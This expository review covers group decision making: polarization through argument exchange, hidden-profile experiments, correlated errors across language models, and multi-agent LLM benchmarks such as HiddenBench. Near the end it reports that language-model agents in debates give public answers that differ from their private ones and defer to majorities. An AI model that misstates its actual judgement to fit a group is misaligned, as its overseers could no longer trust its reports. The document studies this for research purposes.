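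People can also polarize by repeating what they already think, even without new arguments. Brauer and colleagues formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students spoke in pairs for 30 seconds each, on a schedule that separately varied how often each student stated a view and how often she heard one. Students who stated their view on an issue more often became more extreme on it. The effect was stronger in groups whose members took up one another's arguments, and a second study confirmed this by telling some groups to reuse each other's arguments and others not to. Repetition therefore makes the problem of a one-sided pool of arguments worse, because members may grow more confident even after they run out of new things to say.

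### How exchanging arguments can divide a group

Groups sometimes split into two opposing camps, which is called bi-polarization. Many models explain this by assuming that people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) shows that the exchange of arguments can produce the same split without this assumption.

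In their computer model, each agent has a limited number of arguments in mind. Its opinion is the number of arguments for, minus the number against, divided by the total. An opinion therefore ranges from −1, when an agent has only arguments against, to +1, when it has only arguments for. Each step of the simulation works as follows:

1. The program picks an agent at random.
2. It picks a partner for that agent, usually one with a similar opinion. A setting called *h* controls how strongly similarity affects this choice.
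3. The agent adopts one of the partner's arguments, chosen at random.
4. If the argument is new to the agent, it forgets the one that it has gone longest without hearing.

In one simulation, 100 agents each started with five arguments for and five against, drawn from thirty of each, so every agent's opinion was zero. An agent that learned an argument for and forgot one against then had six for and four against, and an opinion of +0.2. Because *h* was high, it mostly met others who had moved the same way, and they were more likely to give it another argument for than one against. After about 30,000 steps, the population had almost entirely split into two camps of roughly equal size, at −1 and +1. If the agents had averaged their opinions instead, no opinion would have changed, because they all agreed at the start.

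Mäs and Flache then varied *h* in groups of 20 agents whose initial opinions differed, and ran 500 simulations for each value. Every group reached consensus when *h* was below 3. At 3, one group split completely, and such splits became more common as *h* rose. So agents must prefer similar partners quite strongly before argument exchange divides them.

Each agent in this model could keep six of the 40 available arguments in mind. Once the agents reached consensus, they all had the same six in mind, and they could not recover the other 34 because they could pass on only arguments they currently had in mind.

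A laboratory experiment with 96 people supported the main claim, as discussion groups bi-polarized by exchanging arguments even without anyone moving away from a disliked source. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* adds support from two further experiments, in which participants did not move away from a source's opinion even when the experimenters had led them to dislike the source. Generally, the further participants' opinions started from the source's, the more they shifted towards it.

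Mäs and Flache's agents treat all arguments equally, but people usually do not. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) reports an experiment on energy policy in which participants strongly tended to rate arguments as more persuasive when the arguments fit their existing attitudes. Adding this bias to an argument-exchange model made it fit the participants' attitude changes better. In simulations, a weak bias helped groups decide faster, while a strong one produced lasting conflict between subgroups. Biased weighing can therefore also divide a group, but persuasive arguments theory can explain why groups become more extreme without it.

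### Arguments that nobody has conceived

In the street example, people outside the committee knew the missing arguments and could have supplied them. Sometimes nobody has thought of the missing argument yet.

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford calls a version of this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he points out that scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. This method is reliable only if the correct theory is among those they consider. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass on the parent's traits. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same line of hereditary material. Francis Galton and August Weismann later developed theories of this kind,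 and Stanford argues that they too overlooked further alternatives.

Stanford concludes that today's scientists probably also overlook serious alternatives to their most fundamental theories. Critics reply that modern scientific communities are far larger and search more thoroughly. Stanford responds that peer review and competition for grants may make these communities more conservative. Either way, a committee faces the same difficulty when it compares three options and eliminates two. Even an excellent comparison gives it no reason to prefer the remaining option to a fourth that nobody has proposed.

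Game theorists study a related condition called unawareness. Someone who wonders whether a bridge has rusted is uncertain, but she can look for an answer. If she has never heard of metal fatigue, she doesn't know whether the bridge suffers from it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know. In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that standard models of knowledge cannot represent this condition in any useful way. In those models, every agent reasons about a complete list of the ways the world might be. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper later developed models in which agents can have different lists, some less detailed than others.

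The difference affects what a listener can learn from silence. Suppose an engineer wants the group to choose a particular bridge design, and everyone knows that she has a strength test result she could show them with no effort. If the result were excellent, she would show it. If she doesn't, the others will assume that it is less than excellent, so she would do better to show even a good result. The same reasoning then applies to a fair result, and so on down to the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a suspicious listener can get a speaker to reveal nearly everything in this way.

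A listener can draw a conclusion from a speaker's silence only if the listener knows what the speaker might be leaving out. If an engineer has tested for metal fatigue but doesn't report the result, a listener who has never heard of metal fatigue will not notice the omission. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show that the argument from silence can fail when the listener is unaware of the relevant feature. The problem is worse if nobody in the group has the concept, because then no member can bring it up.

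A thoughtful member can still suspect that the group has missed an argument. That suspicion may justify looking further or keeping the decision reversible, but it does not show whether the missing argument favours A or B.

### Agents built on one model

Copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, because the program that runs the model usually chooses each word partly at random. Asking several copies can therefore bring out arguments that one copy left out. If a model includes an argument in 10 percent of its answers and the copies answer independently, the chance that at least one of three copies includes it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With ten copies, the chance is 65 percent. If the model never produces the argument, the chance stays at zero however many copies are added.

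Random variation in a model's output may also be narrower than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model writes varies less than the code in its training data. Changing the instructions or the randomness settings did not solve the problem, which was worse in models that had been trained further on human feedback.

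In Estornell and Liu's model of debate, each response an agent reads shifts the odds between the underlying ideas it might infer, but the question also counts. For a false idea and the true one, the agent's odds are:

odds after reading = odds from the question alone × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here r₁ is how many times more likely the first response is under the false idea than under the true one, and so on up to rₙ. Suppose the agent favours the true idea by ten to one when it has seen only the question. Four responses that are each twice as likely under the false idea multiply that idea's odds by sixteen, so the agent now favours it by 1.6 to one.

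Estornell and Liu prove that if all the agents are identical, the probability that a round of debate changes the most likely idea approaches zero as the number of agents grows. The agents' responses reflect the same leaning, and the effects of those responses multiply, so the leading idea dominates.

They also define a model as having a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that come from a true idea, it treats some false idea as a better explanation of the question. They prove that the expected share of correct final answers falls as more agents have the same misconception.

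These theorems assume that other agents' responses affect an agent only by changing which idea it infers. They therefore largely leave out cases where an agent notices and checks one decisive step in another agent's reasoning. The first theorem also concerns very large groups, and Estornell and Liu's experiments show that small groups of copies of one model can benefit from debate. Six copies of GPT-3.5 raised their accuracy on arithmetic questions from 53 to 88 percent. On yes-or-no questions they gained only 4 percentage points, and six copies of another model, Mistral, lost a point on a test of high-school subjects.

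Other results agreed better with the theory. When Estornell and Liu showed models eleven prepared responses, the models were more likely to give an answer if more of the responses contained it. On three of the four sets of questions, debate also helped less when the opening responses were more alike. The exception was arithmetic, where the measure of similarity worked poorly.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

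Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
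| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. They also did so more often if they were more accurate, even after Kim and colleagues took shared companies into account. Their estimates for Helm imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 percent of their joint errors. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 percent. Sharing a company adds only about 2 points.

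The random baseline exaggerates how surprising this is, because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. If 90 percent of wrong answers to a question fall on the same option, two unrelated models that both get it wrong will agree more than 80 percent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a separate baseline for each pair of models from how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same questions. This helps show whether two models have something unusual in common, but a mistake that tempts every member of a group is just as harmful to its decision whatever the cause.

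*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* also counts questions that only one model gets wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including 10 that both get wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10. Their agreement is 80 percent on Kim and colleagues' measure, which covers only the questions both get wrong. But at least one model is wrong on 30 questions, and they share a wrong answer on only 27 percent of these. On 20 of the 30, one model is right and could correct the other. Discussion could therefore still fix many errors, even if the models usually give the same answer when both are wrong.

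Different models can consistently make the same errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models answered the same six questions incorrectly. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again, so these were not just unlucky guesses. The comparison was small and exploratory, and one result, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. Mistakes in the questions could also explain some of the overlap.

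The overlap was greater still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answer. That seems too generous, because if each question had four options, 15 independent random guesses would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time. A model that is alone in choosing the right answer may not have an argument that could convince the others.

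All these studies compare answers, and models can reach the same answer for different reasons. Open-ended tasks give a better idea of the range of ideas that models might bring to a discussion. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did. This suggests that a group of models may have a narrower argument pool than a group of people of the same size, although doing creative tasks is different from arguing about a decision.

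Asking another model to judge the answers may not reveal the shared mistakes either. Kim and colleagues had models grade one another's leaderboard answers, with each judge using its own answers as the key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

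## Facts that only one member knows

The only member of a group who knows a decisive fact may never mention it, even if the members together know every argument they need. Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, in which shared information (what every member knows) misleads the group unless members pool their unshared information (what only one of them knows). *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) traces the name to a 1988 article by the psychologist Garold Stasser, who had published the experiment that started this line of research with William Titus in 1985.

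Whether unshared information harms a group's decision depends on how the facts are distributed. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people who together know seven facts for option A and four for option B, all equally convincing, so A is the right answer. If each person knows three of the facts for A and two of those for B, everyone favours A before anyone speaks. Suppose instead that all three know the four facts for B and one fact for A, and each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person then knows three facts for A and four for B, so everyone starts out favouring B. The group has the same facts in both cases, but in the second it can find the right answer only through discussion.

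### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus asked 228 university students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Other students had already rated facts about the candidates as positive, neutral or negative. Each candidate's full profile contained 16 facts, and candidate A had twice as many positive ones as B or C.

In one condition, every member read all the facts. In another, each member read only ten facts about each candidate, which made A look poor and B look good:

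| Candidate | Full profile | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 1 positive, 8 neutral, 1 negative |

Each member read a different pair of A's positive facts, so the group still had all eight. A third condition split A's positive facts in the same way, but two members read descriptions that favoured B and the other two read descriptions that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to produce a fuller discussion.

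The students studied the descriptions, privately stated a preference and handed the descriptions back. They then wrote down everything they could remember and met to decide. The instructions had warned all of them that other members might have facts they lacked.

| Condition | Members who preferred A before discussion | Members who preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts shared | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
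| Facts unshared, descriptions favour B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Facts unshared, descriptions split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Only seven of the 38 groups with unshared facts, or 18 percent, chose A. All seven included at least two members who had favoured A from the start, so there is little sign that any group discovered A's merits by talking. Where the descriptions favoured B, support for B rose from 61 percent of members before discussion to 75 percent after. Splitting the initial support between B and C didn't lead groups to A either. Across the whole experiment, when three of the four members initially agreed, the group chose their candidate in 24 of 25 cases.

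After the discussion, the students again wrote down what they remembered. In the groups with unshared facts, most members had read few of the winner's faults, so they should have learned many more if the groups had pooled their facts well. But their recall of these faults did not increase significantly. They did recall more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. Memory is only an indirect record of what people said, but the pattern suggests that the groups mostly discussed facts their members already knew.

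### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus explained the result with a biased sampling model, in which members mention only a sample of what they know. A fact that several people know is more likely to come up because any of them can mention it.

Suppose that each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* members know it, the chance that none of them mentions it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

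chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the example of the four members, everyone knows the three arguments for A, while only one member knows each of the four arguments for B. If *p* is 0.3, each argument for A has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, of coming up, and each argument for B has a probability of 0.30. On average, the group hears about 2.3 arguments for A and 1.2 for B, although the pool contains more arguments for B.

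The group in that example votes for B only if members voice at least three of the four arguments for it. The table shows how the chance of this depends on *p*.

| *p* | Chance that a given argument for A comes up | Chance that a given argument for B comes up | Average number heard for A and for B | Chance that B wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 1.0 and 0.4 | less than 1% |
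| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 2.3 and 1.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.8 and 2.0 | 31% |
| 0.8 | almost 1 | 0.80 | 3.0 and 3.2 | 82% |

In this calculation, members mention only some of what they know, and the facts they share are more likely to come up. The group can therefore reach the wrong answer without groupthink as Janis described it, since nobody is afraid to speak or wants to preserve the group's unity.

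The model also predicts that adding members makes the imbalance worse. If eight people know an argument and *p* is still 0.3, the argument comes up with probability 0.94, while one that only a single member knows still has a probability of 0.30. In practice *p* would probably fall, since each member of a larger group gets less time to speak. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* notes that larger groups typically talk for longer and devote a greater proportion of the discussion to shared information.

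Real discussions don't meet the assumption of independence. One person's remark reminds another of something, and a member may keep quiet about a fact because someone else has just mentioned it. The formula works best as a baseline for what would happen if people had no strategy for choosing what to say.

### Preferences, repetition and reputation

The biased sampling model includes a second bias, towards facts that support what members already prefer. Stasser and Titus suggested that people remember such facts more easily, and that groups expect their members to argue for the option they favour. In the student experiment, both biases worked against A, so we cannot tell from its results how much each contributed.

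Preferences can also affect how members judge a fact once they hear it. In 2003, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested this with people working alone. Each participant read part of the information, formed a preference, and then read a record of an invented discussion in which the remaining facts came up. Many kept their first choice, even though they now had all the information and faced no pressure from other members. Sampling cannot explain this, because every fact had come up. Participants tended to judge information that fitted their first choice more favourably than information that didn't.

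Repetition may have a similar effect. With four members and *p* at 0.3, an argument everyone knows gets an average of 1.2 mentions, and an argument only one member knows gets 0.3. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that people fail to correct for repetition, so that a fact they hear four times counts for more than a fact they hear once. Consistent with this, Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek found in 2003 that people were more likely to switch from the inferior option to the better one when shared information was not repeated.

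Members may also have a social reason to repeat facts that others already know. In experiments that Gwen Wittenbaum and colleagues published in 1999, participants rated both their partner and themselves as more competent when the partner mentioned facts the participants already knew. A listener can confirm a familiar fact at once but has to take an unfamiliar one on trust. If members sense this, they have an incentive to repeat common knowledge even when nobody disapproves of dissent.

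Groups can choose badly even when their members' interests don't conflict. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* tested groups whose members were all given the same preferences over the features of the options and paid for good choices. These groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Conflicting interests may make matters worse in some real groups, because someone who wants her own favourite to win has a reason to hide facts against it.

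These explanations are compatible, and Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) organize them in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*. A group can discuss too little information or a biased selection of it, and its members can process what they hear too little or in a biased way. *Process gains in group decision making* estimated that groups would often fail to solve hidden profiles even if nothing went wrong in their interaction. It also found that discussing too little information mattered more than discussing a biased selection of it.

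In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member knew the same half of the facts, and the experimenters divided the other half among them. The groups talked more about the shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed measurably affected the quality of their decisions. So members have to voice unshared facts for the group to do well, although Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's results show that this may not be enough.

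Members' beliefs about the task may also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart gave groups a murder mystery. They led some groups to believe that the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit, and others that it was insufficient and called for a judgement. The groups that thought they could solve the case did better when critical clues were unshared. People who think a clue can settle the case have a reason to look for it, whereas people who think they are only comparing opinions may stop once most of them agree.

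Studies differ on whether initial disagreement helps groups make better decisions. It did not help in the student president experiment, but *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* found that groups made better decisions when their members began with different preferences, even if nobody initially preferred the right option.

### The size of the effect

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, by about two standard deviations. Psychologists usually consider 0.8 standard deviations a large effect. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

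If that figure refers to odds, as is common in meta-analyses of this kind, the drop in correct choices is still very large but less than eightfold. For example, if groups with full information choose correctly 80 percent of the time, their odds are four to one. Odds eight times lower are one to two, so groups with a hidden profile would choose correctly about 33 percent of the time. If the figure referred to probability, they would do so only 10 percent of the time.

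Lu, Yuan and McLeod compared two measures of how well groups pooled their information. One was coverage, the share of all available unshared facts that the group mentioned. The other was focus, the share of the discussion spent on unshared facts. Both were associated with better decisions, coverage more strongly than focus. This fits the four-member example, where the group needs to hear nearly all of the arguments for B and gains nothing from hearing one repeatedly. Whether groups met in person or communicated by computer made no detectable difference.

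An earlier meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch covered 72 studies of information sharing in teams generally, with 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that these groups also spent most of their time on information everyone already had. They performed better on problems with a correct answer than on matters of opinion, which is consistent with the murder mystery experiment.

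The meta-analyses are better evidence for the size of the effect than for its cause. *Quality of group decisions by board members* summarizes Lu, Yuan and McLeod's findings as a confirmation bias, in which groups stick with the option most members preferred beforehand. But groups that sampled facts at random would usually stick with that option too, as the four members do when *p* is low.

### HiddenBench

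Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted this research for language models in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*. Their first version tested six models on nine tasks. An expanded version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks, and tested 15 models on it.

In one of the tasks, four leaders of a mountain village have to choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City, East Town and North Hill have each prepared some kind of shelter, and that the river is still below the bridge to West City. Each leader also knows one of these facts:

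- The truck bringing supplies from East Town got stuck in the tunnel.
- A huge fire is stopping that truck and every other vehicle on its route.
- Fallen trees have closed the walking trails.
- A mudslide has just covered the driveway to North Hill.

The first two facts together show that the tunnel to East Town is impassable. The other two together rule out North Hill, which people can reach only by the driveway or the trails. That leaves West City. None of the four facts is conclusive alone. For example, if only the driveway were blocked, villagers could still walk to North Hill.

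Li and colleagues used a language model to write further tasks like this one. They instructed it to make the shared facts point to a wrong option, even when combined with any single unshared fact, and to make the right answer uncertain if any one unshared fact was missing. Such tasks are stricter than the example of the four members, where three of the four arguments are enough for B to win a vote. Even if each of four facts came up with probability 0.74, independently of the others, all four would come up in only 30 percent of discussions.

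Agents in HiddenBench vote alone, discuss the problem, then vote again. After discussion, agents that held different facts chose the right option 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts.

Part of this gap comes from how Li and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept only tasks that agents with all the facts got right at least about 80 percent of the time and that agents with partial facts got right at most about 20 percent of the time before discussion. The more informative result is that discussion closed so little of the distance between those two scores.

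The failures persisted when Li and colleagues varied the prompts and the number of rounds, and they worsened in larger groups. The sampling model would predict this effect of group size, since each additional agent can repeat the shared facts. In tasks where each agent holds one essential fact, a larger group also has more facts to collect. Accuracy improved when a structured protocol prescribed how agents should exchange information. The protocol changed neither the models nor the facts, so at least part of the failure must come from how the agents communicate rather than from their ability to reason.

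Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did better than most of the other models, but neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. A developer who chooses the model with the best individual scores may therefore not get the best team.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

The 2025 version gives more detail on six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (both April 2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 (both December 2024), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025). Six models and nine tasks make 54 pairings. Discussion significantly improved accuracy in about 41 percent of them, and in 87 percent, agents with all the facts did significantly better than groups in which the facts were split among members. On a task that Li and colleagues adapted from a 2010 teaching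 exercise by Diane Baker, GPT-4.1 agents were right every time when they had all the facts, but only 3 percent of the time when they had to pool them in groups.

Li and colleagues also recruited 96 people and put them in groups of four, with eight groups for each of three versions of the evacuation task. Each group discussed the problem in an online chat for 15 minutes. Participants earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if everyone else in their group was also correct.

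| Participants | Right before discussion, facts distributed | Right after discussion, facts distributed | Right when working alone with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1.1% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| People | 19.8% | 15.6% | 41.7% |

After discussion, people and agents were right about equally often. The agents had improved from being almost always wrong, while the people did slightly worse than before, though that change could be due to chance. In the version where North Hill was the right answer, the shared facts included a reminder that elderly people and children might need help walking. GPT-4.1 agents hardly ever chose North Hill, even after discussion, and people chose it more often. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents were more sensitive to what seemed socially desirable. With eight human groups per version, the comparison can support only broad conclusions.

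Even when they had every fact, both people and agents got these early tasks wrong more than half the time. GPT-4.1 was right 43.3 percent of the time, well below the threshold of about 80 percent that Li and colleagues later set for HiddenBench. Groups' low scores on the evacuation tasks therefore reflect hard puzzles as well as poor pooling of facts.

Discussion helped GPT-4.1 agents more when every agent had all the facts than when the facts were distributed among them. With all the facts, their accuracy rose from 43.3 to 68.9 percent after discussion. The agents could correct one another's reasoning about facts they all had, but they were much worse at discovering facts that only one of them had.

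### Cooperative and combative agents

One possible cause is that language models are too agreeable. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues tested this by adding one of five instructions to the prompts of GPT-4.1 agents. The most cooperative instruction was to aim for consensus, the middle one was to challenge each other's reasoning, and the most combative was to oppose every claim and reject all attempts at agreement. They tested each instruction in 90 discussions.

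As the instructions became more combative, the share of agents who answered correctly rose from 17.8 to 33.9 percent. But the share of groups with a correct majority peaked at 20 percent under a moderately cooperative instruction and fell to zero under the most combative one. Li and colleagues conclude that contradiction improves individual reasoning but makes it harder for groups to converge.

The first half of this conclusion is doubtful. The tasks had three options, so agents who picked one at random would be right 33.3 percent of the time, almost exactly the score of the most combative agents. The cooperative agents scored lower because the shared facts misled them and they stayed together on a wrong option. Agents told to oppose everything may have spread out across the three options. If they had answered independently at random, a majority would still have been right in about 11 percent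 of groups. In fact, no group had a correct majority, which suggests that the agents avoided agreeing with one another, even on the right answer. Showing that contradiction improved their reasoning would require evidence that the combative agents voiced more of the unshared facts or used them in their explanations.

### Whether agents fail to ask what others know

Li and colleagues argue that agents fail in HiddenBench mainly because they don't consider what others might know but have not said. On this account, the agents therefore settle on the shared evidence too early.

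They had little reason to think otherwise. Li and colleagues deliberately did not tell agents that their information differed, to imitate situations where people are unaware of such differences. Each agent received a list of facts in random order, with no sign of which one the others lacked, and was told to keep each response to one or two sentences. An agent that assumed everyone had the same list would see no reason to ask questions, or to mention the fact that only it had rather than any other.

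Lack of direction might not be the whole explanation, though. In the North Hill task, each agent had nine shared facts and one of its own, and spoke 15 times. If it had mentioned one fact at random on each turn, it would have had a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of mentioning its own at least once. All four unshared facts would have come up in about 40 percent of discussions. Yet GPT-4.1 agents chose the right answer only 3.3 percent of the time. Either they were less likely to mention these facts than an agent picking at random, or hearing them did not change their votes. The first possibility fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis better.

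Other failures would produce the same low scores. An agent may mention its fact once, and the others may then leave it out of their later messages. An agent may also work out the right answer but publicly defer to the majority. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) investigates this possibility by asking agents for private answers as well as public ones. Asking more questions would do little to fix either problem.

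Research on people suggests that a simple warning isn't enough. Stasser and Titus told the students in their study that others might have different facts, but 82 percent of the groups with unshared facts still missed the best candidate. Agents may respond differently, partly because their facts stay in the prompt throughout the discussion, while the students had to give up their descriptions of the candidates beforehand and rely on memory.

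Some newer tests tell agents that they may have different information. The hidden-profile prompt in *CollabSim* (2026) tells agents that others may have information they lack and that they should share what they know. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests whether agents who know that information is unevenly distributed give the right facts to the right recipients. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1. This score also depends on whether agents kept confidential facts private, so it does not directly measure pooling, but it does show that agents have trouble managing information even when they know that others lack it.

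*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports Li and colleagues more directly, though in a different setting. It tested models on requests from users who had misunderstood their own problem. For example, a user might ask to reinstall a software package when it is already installed and the program is looking for it in the wrong place. One prompt only asked the model to help the user, while another asked it to first infer what the user believed and then use that inference in its solution. The second prompt raised the average solution score by about 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by nearly 12 for Qwen3.8-27B. So models may be able to work out what somebody else knows, yet fail to use this ability unless a prompt asks for it.

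A user's mistaken belief is easier to notice than a colleague's unspoken fact, because the user's request contains clues. To test whether the same remedy works in groups, a researcher would have to tell some groups to consider what others know, then count both the unshared facts that came up and the groups that were right. If the instruction brought out more facts but accuracy stayed low, the main problem would be how agents use facts after hearing them. A designer could also avoid relying on agents to ask. In *Consilience* (2026), a separate program chooses which agent speaks next in a hidden-profile task, but doesn't supply facts or answer the question itself.

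### How far hidden profiles resemble real decisions

Researchers design hidden profiles so that the shared facts point to a wrong option and the unshared facts reveal the right one. In most real decisions, nobody arranges the evidence this way. If the unshared facts support the same option as the shared ones, a group that ignores them will still choose correctly. The failure rates in these experiments therefore measure how groups perform when they need to pool their unshared facts, not how often groups make mistakes in general.

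In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss of accuracy from distributing information than HiddenBench did. They divided medical cases among agents by type of clinical information, and disaster reports among agents representing bodies such as hospitals and emergency services. When all the information was reliable, accuracy was 6.9 and 12.4 percent lower in their two comparisons with agents that had everything. In HiddenBench, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 30.1 percent, a relative drop of 63 percent.

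However, Wan and colleagues also checked how many of the original facts the agents could reconstruct after working together. This measure fell by about 34 percent in both comparisons. The agents had lost track of many facts but could often answer the question without them. A later question might depend on those facts, so a correct decision is weak evidence that a group has pooled what its members know.

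Laboratory groups may also do worse than real ones because their members are usually strangers, who don't know who is likely to have what information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did better when not everyone had the critical clues. Groups of acquaintances pooled their information, while strangers tended to combine their existing opinions. This is another reason to doubt the idea, which Janis's theory might suggest, that closeness in itself suppresses information.

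Experts have this problem too. In 1996, James Larson and colleagues showed the members of medical teams different versions of a videotaped interview with a patient, then asked each team for a diagnosis. Much like students, the physicians discussed shared information earlier and more often than unshared information. Unlike participants in most hidden-profile experiments, though, physicians in a hospital can go back to the patient or read the notes.

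For AI agents, the least realistic feature of HiddenBench may be that nobody tells them their information differs. A developer who gives one agent a company's financial records and another its legal files knows this and can say so in their prompts. HiddenBench is more like a case where agents separately search the web or read a long set of documents. Each agent may find facts the others missed, and neither the agents nor the developer can tell in advance which facts those will be.

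## Disagreement that members do not voice

An agent that works out the right answer to a hidden-profile task may still post the majority's answer. People do this too. Someone may join a majority because she wants the others' approval, because she infers from their choices that they know something she doesn't, or because they persuaded her with an argument. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative influence, the wish for approval, from informational influence, which covers the other two reasons.

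A member who goes along with the group only for approval would vote differently in a secret ballot, but one who does so because she trusts the others' judgement would still vote with them, even though the group hasn't heard her argument.

### Asch's experiments

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked groups of students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. All but one member of each group were secretly working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant's turn. The real participants went along with the wrong answer on about 37 percent of those trials, though about a quarter of them never did. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time.

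The right answer was easy to see, so participants had little reason to think that the others knew better. Many probably just didn't want to stand out. Participants made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers privately while the others spoke, which supports this explanation. Errors also fell sharply when one other person gave the right answer. That result is harder to interpret, because an ally makes dissent less lonely but also reassures the participant that he is seeing correctly.

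Asch's interviews suggest that some participants conformed despite knowing that the majority was wrong, while others concluded that they must be misjudging the lines. Deutsch and Gerard found that people conformed less when they sat in separate booths and answered anonymously, though some still conformed. People who wrote down their own answer before learning the others' also conformed much less.

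Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, compared public and private answers from language models. They gave copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, different national identities and had them debate international relations in groups of five. Each agent answered privately before and after the debate. Of the agents who began as the only dissenter in their group, 47 percent gave their original answer again in private afterwards. Yet on average, about 43 percent of the answers these agents gave during the debate had differed from their original answer.

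The agents behaved somewhat differently from Asch's participants. Of the lone dissenters, 53 percent changed their private answer when they faced a united majority of four. When the group split three to one to one, 76 percent of the agents in the minority did so, even though the majority was smaller. Some changes also had no obvious social cause. About 16 percent of the private answers after debate matched neither the agent's original answer nor anything any agent had said.

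A gap between a language model's public and private answers shows that its answer depends on whether the prompt describes an audience, but doesn't show that the model wants approval.

### Information cascades

Two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people can follow a wrong majority even if they care only about being right. This can happen in an information cascade, where members choose one after another and, from some point on, each rationally follows earlier choices and ignores her private evidence.

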